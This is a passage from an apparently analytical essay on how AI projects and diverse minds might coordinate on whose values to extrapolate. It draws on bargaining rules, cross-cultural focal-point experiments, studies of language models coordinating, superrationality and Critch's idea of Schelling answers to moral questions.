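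The egalitarian and utilitarian rules also assume that A's gains and B's gains can be compared. If B's gains are measured on a scale with numbers four times as large, B can gain up to 200. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still split the resource in half, but the egalitarian rule now gives A two-thirds of it instead of one-third, and the utilitarian rule gives all of it to B instead of A. Extrapolated wishes don't come with a scale that different people share. Roth's players faced a milder version of this problem when they had to decide whether to equalise lottery tickets or money. People would also have reason to exaggerate their gains if the utilitarian rule were used, and to understate them if the egalitarian rule were used.

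A and B could try to agree on a rule before dividing anything. But if they know their positions, A will prefer the Nash rule, which gives it 50 instead of 33.3, and B will prefer the egalitarian rule, which gives it 33.3 instead of 25. They are then back in a coordination game with a conflict of interest.

Not knowing who will be A could help them agree, as not knowing the AI's answer helps the physicists. With an even chance of either position, each person can expect an average of 37.5 from the Nash rule, 33.3 from the egalitarian rule and 50 from the utilitarian rule. Someone who cared only about the average would choose the utilitarian rule, but it leaves B with nothing, so someone who cared most about the worst result they could get would choose the egalitarian rule. Even people who don't know what they stand to gain, then, may not find the same rule obvious.

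### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether such disagreements would stop AI agents from cooperating. They had in mind negotiating systems that companies train separately and that interact only after deployment. One of their test games was a lopsided battle of the sexes, in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert.

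| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Matching on Bach gives the players a larger total payoff than matching on Stravinsky, 5 against 4, but matching on Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. Choosing the concert by a coin toss that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, the largest product of the two players' payoffs. If matching instead pays 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, the same coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average and is acceptable under every rule that treats the players alike.

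The agents played this game repeatedly. Some used a version of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns to cooperate according to a chosen fairness rule and punishes a partner that stops cooperating. Others, as they learned, took into account how their behaviour would affect what their partner learned. The researchers compared pairs of agents that had trained together and pairs that had trained apart.

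In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained separately usually still cooperated. In the lopsided games, separately trained agents that shared a fairness rule did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that didn't share one did much worse. In one of these games, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins took both players to collect but benefited one of them more. An agent that aimed for equality would expect the worse-off player to take an extra coin sometimes, but an agent that aimed for the largest total could treat this as cheating and punish it.

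Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable fairness rules. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different rule from the list, it picked again from its own list instead of punishing the partner. Coordination then failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts two rules will end up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. Each developer would therefore like the other's agent to be the flexible one, and if both build inflexible agents, those agents may again have no rule in common.

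These agents were small and trained for particular games, and the experimenters told each one its partner's exact preferences. Current language models can discuss fairness and were trained on a great deal of human argument about it, so they might resolve such disagreements more easily. But they could also argue at length for whichever rule suits their developer.

### When a fair price stops being obvious

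The same problem arises for people who can't bargain at all. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* discusses people who cooperate without communicating because each treats their own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and each thinks the other is 50 percentage points more likely to pay if they themselves pay. Each then expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying, and the obvious deal is for both to pay.

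Now suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. If he sends t dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − t. Both benefit if t is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden finds it plausible that the most natural choice is $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents. But the Nash rule gives $2.25, and the total expected gain is largest at $2, where Alice gains nothing. Bob would refuse to send $3 because he would expect to lose 50 cents, though $3 might seem the most obvious choice because it leaves each of them $2 better off if both pay.

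A deal can benefit both Alice and Bob if the influence each thinks they have over the other and the benefit each can provide per dollar of cost, all multiplied together, come to more than 1. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. They need to compare their gains only to choose a fair price. They also need common knowledge of all these numbers, though Finnveden thinks some uncertainty would make fair deals harder to find without ruling out cooperation.

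A larger group might not settle on a rule that includes everyone, either. In another of Finnveden's examples, two people can gain $2 each by cooperating in a way that costs a third person $2. If all three cooperate, they gain $3 in total. The first two won't accept less than the $4 they can get without the third person, who would then lose at least $1 and would prefer that nobody cooperated.

### The contributors' veto

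The contributors' veto, Yudkowsky's remedy for a majority with horrible extrapolated wishes, works in three stages.

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV as if nobody were going to check it. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes that worry.
2. It works out a CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, which can approve or reject everyone's CEV but can't revise it. The AI runs everyone's CEV if the contributors approve.
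3. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would act alone and ignore others' welfare if they had the power. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors should reject the first result only if it is too horrible to allow, not because they expect to like the fallback better, so the AI also removes strategic considerations from their judgement. Yudkowsky defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally is in a poor position to complain when the project unilaterally leaves that part of them out.

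The veto might also have stopped Cederborg's fanatics, because decent contributors would reject a future that the fanatics had extorted, and the fallback would probably remove the wish to punish heretics. But the contributors' wishes also have to be combined somehow, so the same question about procedure arises within a smaller group.

People thinking separately seem unlikely to arrive at this scheme. Many might think of equal votes for everyone, and some might add a veto. Far fewer would add the same second vote, define contribution in the same way, or remove the same parts of people's wishes. The veto also makes the scheme asymmetric, because if a contributor and an outsider trade places, the outsider gains a say in the veto and the contributor loses it.

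The scheme could still become focal because Yudkowsky published it. Schelling's respondents accepted a mediator's odd-looking division of $16, and people who all knew of one detailed proposal might likewise settle on it. But they would be choosing it because they all knew of it, and could have settled just as easily on a different published proposal.

### A developer asks the public

AI developers have begun asking the public how their systems should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise based on the company's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to act. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

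Participants ranked sample answers rather than reviewing the rules themselves. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best response, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. It then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so the agreement may partly reflect that training.

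Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. They accepted some, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. The company had already decided it would be less likely to change rules at higher levels of the Spec. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

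The rule for combining people's answers can change the result. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released criteria that the same participants had rated from −10 to 10, including some they had written themselves. To score a model's answer, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. This choice determines how much the number of raters counts relative to the strength of their ratings. For example, a criterion that one person rates 8 counts for 8, while one that 16 people rate 4.5 on average counts for 9. The second criterion would lose by 4.5 to 8 under a simple average and win by 72 to 8 under a sum of all the ratings.

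The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt, with at most four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. They acknowledge that this list often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list had one criterion to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it and another to include relevant Islamic context, but the short list had neither. In a later test, the scores correctly predicted an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60 percent of the time. On about 75 percent of pairs, they matched the combined ranking of everyone who had judged the answers.

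OpenAI's reviewers had more power than the contributors in Yudkowsky's scheme, since they could choose among the public's proposals and rewrite them. That is a reasonable precaution with 1,000 people and rules that the company can revise next year, but it gave the public only an advisory role. Other exercises don't involve choosing rules. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked users of its Claude models in 159 countries about their hopes and fears.

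Participants in these exercises had nothing to gain by matching anyone else's views, so their answers are not evidence of a focal point.

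## When the choosers do not share the same instinct

The reader who in 2011 compared favouring one's own group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma thought that whether this is a mistake depends partly on how similar your thought processes are to other people's. In the discussion under *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, this reader asked whether other people's "first instinct" is also to favour their own group, whether they know what you are planning, and whether they would favour their own group if they knew that you were favouring yours.

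People can fail to match because they think of different options. One participant in the alien vote discussion said that Yudkowsky would be a Schelling point inside the LessWrong community but not outside it. A LessWrong reader who voted for him might have voted the same way as all their friends and still lost.

People can also fail to coordinate because they share an instinct. If two AI projects both choose "my own circle", they follow the same rule but arrive at different extrapolation bases, because "my own" refers to different people for each project.

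A third kind of failure occurs when the same option is obvious to all the choosers, but none of them knows that it is obvious to the others. In the game with two projects and three populations, if both projects chose "everyone", each got 8. If both chose one project's circle, that project got 10 and the other got 5. Suppose "everyone" is the first option that occurs to both projects, but each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will insist on its own circle. Choosing the other's circle is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, while choosing "everyone" is worth at most 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. So each project chooses the other's circle, and they get nothing because their choices don't match.

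A poll would help people who think of different options, because they could all move to the most common answer. It would not help two projects that each insist on their own circle, since it would only confirm that they disagree. The projects that wrongly expected each other to hold out need a public announcement, so that each learns what the other thinks and knows that the other has learned the same.

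### How fast agreement falls

Suppose a share a of the population finds option A obvious, the rest find option B obvious, and everyone chooses what is obvious to them. Two people drawn at random both choose A with probability a² and both choose B with probability (1 − a)², so they match with probability a² + (1 − a)². For n people, the probability that all match is aⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Share who find A obvious | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people |
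|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An option that nine people in ten find obvious is a strong focal point for two people, but ten people who all have to agree will usually fail to match on it.

The model assumes that the choosers come from one population. Suppose that 90 percent of people in one country find A obvious, but only 20 percent do in another. Two people from the first country match 82 percent of the time, and two from the second match 68 percent of the time. A pair with one person from each country matches 26 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), which is worse than tossing coins. An experimenter who tested each country separately would find a good focal point in both.

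Most of this problem would disappear if people knew how many others find each option obvious. Anyone who finds B obvious but knows that most people find A obvious should choose A. If everyone knows the figures and expects the others to act on them, they will all make the same choice. But people usually have to guess the figures, and the easiest evidence to find is their own reaction.

Phlebas used that evidence, reasoning that if Nobel laureates came to mind first, they would probably come to mind for similar people too. This inference is reasonable but weak. Suppose you think the share of people who find A obvious is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and then you notice that A is obvious to you. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next person also finds A obvious is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. But someone who finds B obvious can make the same calculation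 for B, so you can both follow your evidence and still choose differently.

Asking other people gives a much better estimate. If you ask nine more people and they all say A, the estimate rises to (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. That holds only if the nine are a fair sample of the people you have to match, and nine readers of the same web forum would not fairly represent humanity.

### Players in different countries

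In experiments published in 2010, Bardsley and colleagues gave people in Amsterdam and Nottingham 14 lists each and asked them to pick freely, to guess another person's pick, or to match. The results are often read as a contrast between two national instincts. One Amsterdam list was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, where only Mannheim isn't a capital. Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that 17 percent guessed a partner had picked Mannheim, but 44 percent chose it when trying to match. A Nottingham list had Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. On that list, 51 percent guessed Paris and 61 percent chose it when trying to match, so most of them ignored Calais, the only non-capital.

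The averages over all the lists show the same pattern. The table gives the normalised coordination index reported in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026). The index is 1 when people match no more often than chance.

| | Picking freely | Guessing a partner's pick | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

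In Nottingham, people's guesses were already concentrated on a few options, and trying to match added little. In Amsterdam, the guesses were scattered, and people converged only when they had a reason to. If a Dutch player looking for the odd one out had been paired with an English player looking for the famous city, they would have failed to match, even though each one's method worked with players from home.

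But the two groups saw different lists, so nationality may have had nothing to do with it. Paris may stand out more among European capitals than anything does on the Mannheim list. If the groups had swapped lists, the English players might have chosen Mannheim and the Dutch players Paris.

Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same words. They recruited 40 US residents and 40 UK residents online and paid them 10p each time they chose the same word as a partner. Each of the ten lists had three words, nearly all for food or drink, and the most frequent word in American books was always different from the most frequent in British books. For oatmeal, porridge and granola, for example, it was granola in American books and porridge in British ones. Only some players learned which country their partner lived in.

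Players who knew their partner lived in the same country chose that country's most common word 50 percent of the time. The figure was 42 percent for players who knew nothing about their partner, and 31 percent for those whose partner lived in the other country. Sontuoso and Bhatia then used these choices to estimate how often different pairs would match.

| Pair | Told where the partner lives | Not told |
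|---|---|---|
| Two US residents | 55% | 47% |
| Two UK residents | 43% | 39% |
| One of each | 37% | 38% |

Random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time. Two US residents who knew nothing about each other did better because they shared a vocabulary, and knowing that they probably shared it added another eight percentage points. Having the same instinct and knowing about it both helped, as the 2011 reader's questions would suggest.

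Knowing that a partner was foreign didn't help at all. These players gave up their own country's word but didn't converge on another. An American who switches to porridge to suit a British partner will fail to match if the partner has switched to granola. The instructions also said that the partner "may or may not know where you reside", so a player who wanted to switch couldn't tell whether the partner would switch too. The groups were small, and only 20 people were told that their partner was foreign, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

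None of these words favoured anybody, so Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing's 2014 experiment is closer to the choice between "everyone" and one project's circle. Online players, mostly from India and the United States, could match on either of two very unequal outcomes or on an equal one with a slightly smaller total. Players in India aimed for the unequal outcomes more often than players in the United States, and people matched more often with partners from their own country. *Collectivism-individualism*, a later study of culture and focal points, also reports that players' nationality, American or Indian, affected how often they coordinated and how much they earned. An equal split may therefore be the obvious solution in one place and only one of several candidates in another, which would weaken the claim that people everywhere would independently arrive at equal weight for everyone alive.

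There is also some direct evidence on instincts to defect, which the 2011 reader asked about. *Cooperation, decision time, and culture* describes 80 online sessions with 1,462 people, including 1,059 from the United States and 337 from India. They played a repeated public goods game, in which each player can give something up to benefit the neighbours they are connected to. In the first round, nobody knew how their neighbours would behave. Most Americans cooperated, and they decided faster when cooperating than when defecting. Most Indian players defected, and they were faster when defecting.

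If faster choices reflect instinct, these two groups had opposite instincts. Speed is an imperfect sign, since people also decide quickly when a choice seems easy or when they have played similar games before. Paid volunteers on the internet also may not resemble other people in their countries. When their neighbours had failed to cooperate in earlier rounds, however, large majorities of both groups defected, and defecting was the faster choice for both. So a shared instinct isn't always good, since after cooperation has broken down it may be an instinct to look after oneself.

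### Agents that learn separately

Researchers who build game-playing AI agents ran into the same difficulty in a purer form, because their agents start with no culture. An agent usually learns a cooperative game by self-play, playing many rounds with copies of itself. The copies settle on conventions that work between them, but training doesn't reward conventions that a stranger could guess.

Hengyuan Hu and three colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, and chance early in training determines which. It scores 1 every time it plays with a copy of itself, but with an agent from another laboratory it matches one time in nine and averages 0.11. If both laboratories' agents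 had pulled the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9.

In their remedy, other-play, the programmers work out which options are interchangeable and randomly rename them for one of the two copies. If an agent favours "lever 4", its partner's "lever 4" may now be any of the nine, so the agent's average payoff falls to 1/9 during training as well. Only the tenth lever is unaffected by the renaming, so the agent learns to pull it.

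Other-play is a mechanical version of the swap test for symmetric focal points. Aharon and colleagues describe the general case in an appendix. When two players find different things salient, normally no option is guaranteed to be focal for both. They can still choose the same option if they agree about which options are interchangeable and exactly one option has no counterpart. For example, a farmer and a physicist may react quite differently to Nobel laureates and still both see that "everyone" is the only base in the two-project game that favours neither project.

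The requirement that exactly one option qualify is demanding. In 2021 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied label-free coordination, in which separate teams must train agents for a game without sharing any names for its parts. They found that other-play can have several equally good solutions that don't work with one another, so the teams may still end up with incompatible agents unless they also share a way to break ties. The choice of an extrapolation base has the same problem, since many bases pass the swap test.

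In what researchers now call zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents must cooperate with partners they have never met. This recently became much easier, for reasons that had little to do with symmetry. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play cooperative games and improve them using only the results of self-play. The programs achieved the best results so far on two standard tests, Overcooked V2 and Yokai, where many researchers had expected progress to require new training methods.

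Chirra and colleagues also tried telling the agents what the conventions were. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints, experienced players agree in advance what a hint will mean. Agents that had read such conventions in plain English worked better with an unfamiliar Hanabi program than agents built with rival methods did. Where this is possible, writing the convention down for everyone to read is the easiest way to make up for a missing instinct.

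### Language models as choosers

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it might choose the same focal points as people do. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists. They ran each question 90 times with the options in different orders, and told the model that its partner was another language model. In a second version, they told the model that it came from the city in question and that its partner was a person from there. The table gives the coordination index among people and within two families of models.

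| Lists and instructions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, told about the city | | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, told about the city | | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models from one family matched one another about as well as people did, or better. When the researchers pooled seven models from three developers, people matched one another clearly better than the models did on the Nottingham lists. The obvious answer therefore differs somewhat between families, as it might between people in two countries.

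These figures measure how often models match other models, so a high score doesn't mean a model would match a person. One Nottingham list was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match mostly chose Florida, presumably because it is the best known in England. When the researchers advised the models to choose the option most unlike the rest, the models favoured Ontario, the only one in Canada. People scored 2.88 and the models 2.86, so the two groups coordinated about equally well among themselves, but a typical person and a typical model would have chosen different places.

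On another list (1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000), many people chose 2000. Models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Anybody can check this, but it wouldn't occur to most people in Nottingham.

Telling the models about Nottingham helped most when the clue was a familiar custom. When people tried to match each other's choice of a time in the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. After the researchers mentioned the city, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge about people but hadn't used it. The same prompt didn't help with the American states.

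More reasoning didn't help either. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then took the first option on the list, and models often explained that another model would probably do the same. They were right about each other, but the researchers had shuffled the lists, so "the first on my list" was a self-referring rule that led them to different options.

A model's choices can also depend on names that make no difference to the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a study from November 2026, found that GPT models became more likely to reveal information when the researchers renamed the available actions "red light" and "blue light". The study attributed most failures to mismatched assumptions about which conventions the players shared. The models strongly favoured conventions based on the meaning or alphabetical order of the labels. Alphabetical order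 works between two players who both use it and see the same words, but it would be useless to players who see the options in different languages.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sorts models' explanations for their choices by whether they picked the first thing that came to mind, what would come to the other player's mind, or something obvious to anyone solving a coordination problem, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. An explanation isn't proof of how a model reached its answer, as the elaborate arguments for taking the first option show.

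In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of the same model coordinate easily because they share every instinct. They ran 13 models through about 53,000 single-round games, telling each model only that the other players were running the same model. They rotated the labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't count as coordination. They scored the players' joint results from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), with 0 matching the joint result in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium.

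Copies usually did well when players needed to choose the same thing. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible joint result in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. When players needed to choose different things, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies made the same choice. If one player has to give way and nothing determines which, knowing that the other player thinks exactly as you do doesn't help.

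Results in the battle of the sexes were mixed. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, scored between 0.47 and 0.60, while Gemma 4 e4B, a small Google model, scored −0.88, which means that its copies mostly failed to match. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a repeated battle of the sexes in which GPT-4, an older model, stubbornly chose its own favourite in every round and never learned to take turns, although people typically do.

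Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the 11 smaller models in teams, and those models coordinated worse with more players. With two teams of two or three copies and two possible actions, the best score in the coordination game was 0.13. With three actions, even the strongest models scored slightly below 0. Ten copies of one model might still agree on an extrapolation base if a single answer were overwhelmingly obvious to it, but these results give little reason to expect agreement when the answer is less clear.

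### If others reason as I do

The 2011 reader's question about similar thought processes suggests a reason to include everyone even in a true prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two projects got 8 each if both included everyone and 4 each if neither did. If only one did, it got 3 and the other got 10.

Suppose A knows that B reasons exactly as A does and is in the same position. B will then reach the same conclusion as A, so either both get 8 or both get 4. A should therefore include everyone. This reasoning is called superrationality. It is a form of correlated choice, because A treats its own decision as evidence of B's, as Finnveden's Alice and Bob do with each other.

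Many decision theorists reject this argument. A's choice doesn't cause B's, and if B has already chosen, A can still increase its own payoff by favouring its circle. A defender replies that if a project decides to exploit a similar rival, that decision is evidence that the rival is probably doing the same. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice only by the results it causes or also by what it is evidence of. People who only want to match others' choices don't have to settle this, because they just need to predict what others will choose, and they can use their own reaction as evidence before they choose.

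Even for someone who accepts the argument, it applies only if A and B are similar enough. Let s be the probability that B's choice mirrors A's. Otherwise, B chooses independently and includes everyone with probability p.

- Including everyone is worth 8s + (1 − s)(3 + 5p) to A.
- Favouring A's circle is worth 4s + (1 − s)(4 + 6p).
- Including everyone is better if 4s is greater than (1 − s)(1 + p), which means that s must be greater than (1 + p)/(5 + p).

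| Chance that an independent B includes everyone | Similarity that A needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 27% |
| 1 | 33% |

The required similarity is lower than one might expect, because mirroring changes A's payoff by 4, while exploiting an independent B gains A at most 2. The required similarity rises with p because A gains more by exploiting an independent B that is generous.

The condition is much harder to meet with more participants. If one project acting alone can impose its own circle on the world, A needs every other project to mirror its choice. Suppose there are five projects, as the reader counted in 2011, and A thinks each of the other four has an independent 70 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

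The choosers must also reason similarly when they make their final decision. Two directors may have the same education, politics and first thought, and still choose differently if one goes on to think, "The other will include everyone, so I can safely favour my own circle." Each would need to know how the other handles that last step. People rarely know this about their friends, let alone about a rival laboratory in another country. Even the quick responses of the American and Indian players to the same game were opposite.

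Copies of a language model are the best available test, but the results are hard to interpret. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the smaller models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so the copies did better together than if both had always defected. This is consistent with superrational play at least part of the time. But every model was told that it was playing a copy, so there was no comparison group without that information. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that language models are generally surprisingly cooperative in this game, and in one set of experiments were at least as cooperative as a typical person. The copies may therefore have cooperated regardless of who the other player was.

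The 2011 reader also asked whether the others know what you are planning. If B sees A's choice first and will copy it, A gets 8 for including everyone and 4 for favouring its own circle, and does not need a theory about similar minds to decide. If B will favour its own circle regardless, A gets 3 for including everyone and 4 for favouring its own circle. Being open about one's plans helps only if the other chooser's decision depends on them.

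Correlated choice doesn't necessarily give everyone equal weight either. The participant in *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* who wrote out an inner monologue considered the objection that everybody would be worse off if everybody extrapolated only themselves. The participant's answer was "UDT", short for updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent following this theory chooses the policy it would have wanted to adopt beforehand, taking into account that agents who reason the same way will adopt it too. The participant concluded that other people's wishes would count "in proportion to their power to stop me".

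A stronger project may not even have that reason to compromise. Suppose A usually wins when both projects favour their own circles, so that A gets 9 and B gets 1 instead of 4 each. A would then prefer this outcome to both projects including everyone, which gives A only 8. A would choose its own circle even if it were certain that B reasons exactly as it does.

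## Moral answers that very different minds might converge on

Two people in different countries may fail to match even on a word for a breakfast cereal. The mathematician and AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues in his essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (28 February 2026) that much more diverse minds could still match on some moral questions if they were all trying to. If he is right, an AI's designers could take some of its values from answers that don't depend on which humans they consult.

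### Asking for the most common answer

A poll shows what the members of a population P think about a question Q. Critch instead asks what P's most common answer to Q would be if everyone answered separately and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. He writes this new question as S(P,Q) and calls its answer the Schelling answer to Q.

The definition is circular, because each respondent has to predict answers that depend on other people's predictions, but Q gives them all the same starting point. If a stranger asks you whether Asia is big, you might wonder what they are comparing it with, but you will say yes if you and a large crowd win by all giving the same answer. Critch cites a 2013 study in which the economists Krupka and Weber used similar coordination games to find out what survey participants considered right or wrong.

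A Schelling answer in this sense can be much weaker than a focal point. If 50.1 percent of respondents would say "good", then "good" is the Schelling answer by definition. Critch uses this definition to argue that nearly every question with two answers has a Schelling answer, since an exact tie is very unlikely. But with a 50.1 percent majority, two random respondents would match 50.0002 percent of the time, which is practically the same as tossing coins. For "good" to be a focal point, each respondent would need a reason to expect the others to say it.

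### Three meetings in Paris

Critch uses three versions of a puzzle to explain how such grounds could arise. You have agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow during the day, but neither of you has suggested a time or place.

1. You have lost your phone and computer. The other person may have sent you details, and may think you received them.
2. The phone network and the internet are down all over Paris, and this is common knowledge between you.
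3. Ten other people, drawn at random from everyone alive, are in the same position as the two of you. All twelve try to go where the largest number will go, and this too is common knowledge.

Critch expects readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. He also expects them to feel more confident when the network is down than when they have lost their own phone, because in an outage the other person must be solving the same puzzle. He thinks the ten strangers should make them more confident still.

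Larger groups match less often when everyone has to choose the same answer, but here you only have to choose the most common one. This is easier in a larger group because individual oddities tend to cancel out.

Suppose 60 percent of people would go to the Eiffel Tower and the rest to Notre-Dame, and you go to the tower. The table gives the chance that most of the others go there too. In the last column, you think there is a 30 percent chance that the shares are reversed.

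| Other people | You know the tower is more popular | You are 70 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 69% |

In the last column, your confidence can never rise above 70 percent, however many people join. A larger group removes the effect of chance, but it doesn't help you learn which place is more popular. If you are wrong about that, adding people makes it more certain that you will go to the wrong place.

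Some of Critch's readers would have gone elsewhere. One who had lived in Paris for years thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures road distances. Another guessed that travellers in this position would usually meet at an airport. If the ten strangers were Parisians, a tourist heading for the Eiffel Tower might have reason to be less confident.

Critch then supposes that people dislike the walk and won't set out unless they expect to succeed. As the pool of possible participants grows, each person becomes more confident and more likely to set out. Knowing this about one another makes them more confident still, so even more of them set out. He calls this the Schelling participation effect, and says it begins only once people's individual confidence passes some threshold.

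The feedback can also work in reverse. If you value the meeting at 10 and avoiding the walk at 6.5, you should go only if your chance of success is above 65 percent. Someone who is 70 percent sure about the tower would stay in the hotel if there were 11 others but set out if there were 101, provided the others set out too. If everyone expects the others to stay in, everyone is right to stay in. Critch has tried such puzzles on groups of strangers of different sizes, but he gives no figures.

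### The argument about stealing

Critch applies the idea to morality by taking the population to be every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation, including those we could never meet. These civilisations share only what any civilisation learns from having to survive and grow, not landmarks like the Eiffel Tower.

They must judge only one aspect of an action, as either "good" or "bad". "Lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan, though something else might outweigh it.

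Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines without mentioning humans or money. To steal is to take resources from an agent that can coordinate with others, without its permission and in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Predators and parasites don't count as thieves when their behaviour is part of a stable, expected pattern.

1. It is easy to imagine a civilisation in which the dominant norm is that stealing is bad, because anything that makes plans needs to rely on its resources.
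2. It is hard to imagine one in which the dominant norm is that stealing is good, because each part would have to spend heavily on guarding itself against every other part.
3. Many kinds of mind could easily notice this difference.
4. A respondent who notices it will expect others to notice it too, and will expect them to expect the same, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to match on.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the Schelling answer.

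The claim that civilisations need some norm against stealing is well supported. Critch points out that even a bacterium dies if its chemical pathways interfere with one another too much, and that computers crash when programs use memory already allocated to other programs. His argument doesn't depend on private property, since members of a commune also need to know who is using the tractor.

A civilisation that praises stealing is hard to imagine, in large part because of how stealing is defined. Critch largely accepts this. He replies that the basic argument has to be nearly trivial, because otherwise he couldn't expect distant minds to find it, and that the interesting part is how matching amplifies it. The reply is fair, but it means the method works best on questions where people least needed help.

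The claim that minds in general would notice the difference is a guess about psychology that nobody can test on aliens. The amplification also works only if some respondents lean towards "bad" before they begin predicting one another. Otherwise they will be stuck in the same regress as Gilbert's Sally and Joe.

Many human groups have punished theft at home and celebrated raids on their neighbours. Critch argues that such a group already condemns stealing among those it cooperates with, but limits its cooperation to a narrow set of people. Groups also belong to larger systems, which do better without theft too. He calls a norm scale-invariant if it helps at each level, from individuals to whole civilisations.

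One reader thought raiders would find the question badly put. Asked separately about stealing from insiders and from outsiders, raiders might expect everyone to call the first "bad" and the second "good". Critch expected "bad" for both, but conceded that respondents might pick stealing from outsiders if they had to say which was better. The Schelling answer therefore depends partly on how the question sorts actions, much as the students' choice of a card depended on how they sorted the names. The reader also observed that laws are harder to enforce between nations than between neighbours, which would make raiding harder for nations to give up.

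### Recognising a norm without following it

Critch distinguishes recognising a norm (knowing that it is the Schelling answer), endorsing it (telling others that it is good) and following it (acting on it at least some of the time). In some communities where he grew up, people trying to match each other's answers on a survey would confidently have said that premarital sex is bad, even though most of them were having it.

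An answer may be a Schelling point even if hardly anyone follows it. Suppose 1 percent of a population follows the norm "X is good" and gains a little from it, almost nobody follows "X is bad", and everyone else has no norm about X. If people can easily work out that "X is good" is the more useful norm, the whole population might give that answer when trying to match each other's answers.

Given this distinction, a civilisation of thieves is not a counterexample to the argument, because its members could still know what everyone would say about theft. But the distinction also makes the conclusion less reassuring, since an AI could give the Schelling answer to every moral question and still steal.

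### When the best reason is hard to find

Critch gives an example in which simple reasons point the wrong way. Suppose the population's own opinions about some question are as follows.

| Share of the population | Opinion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
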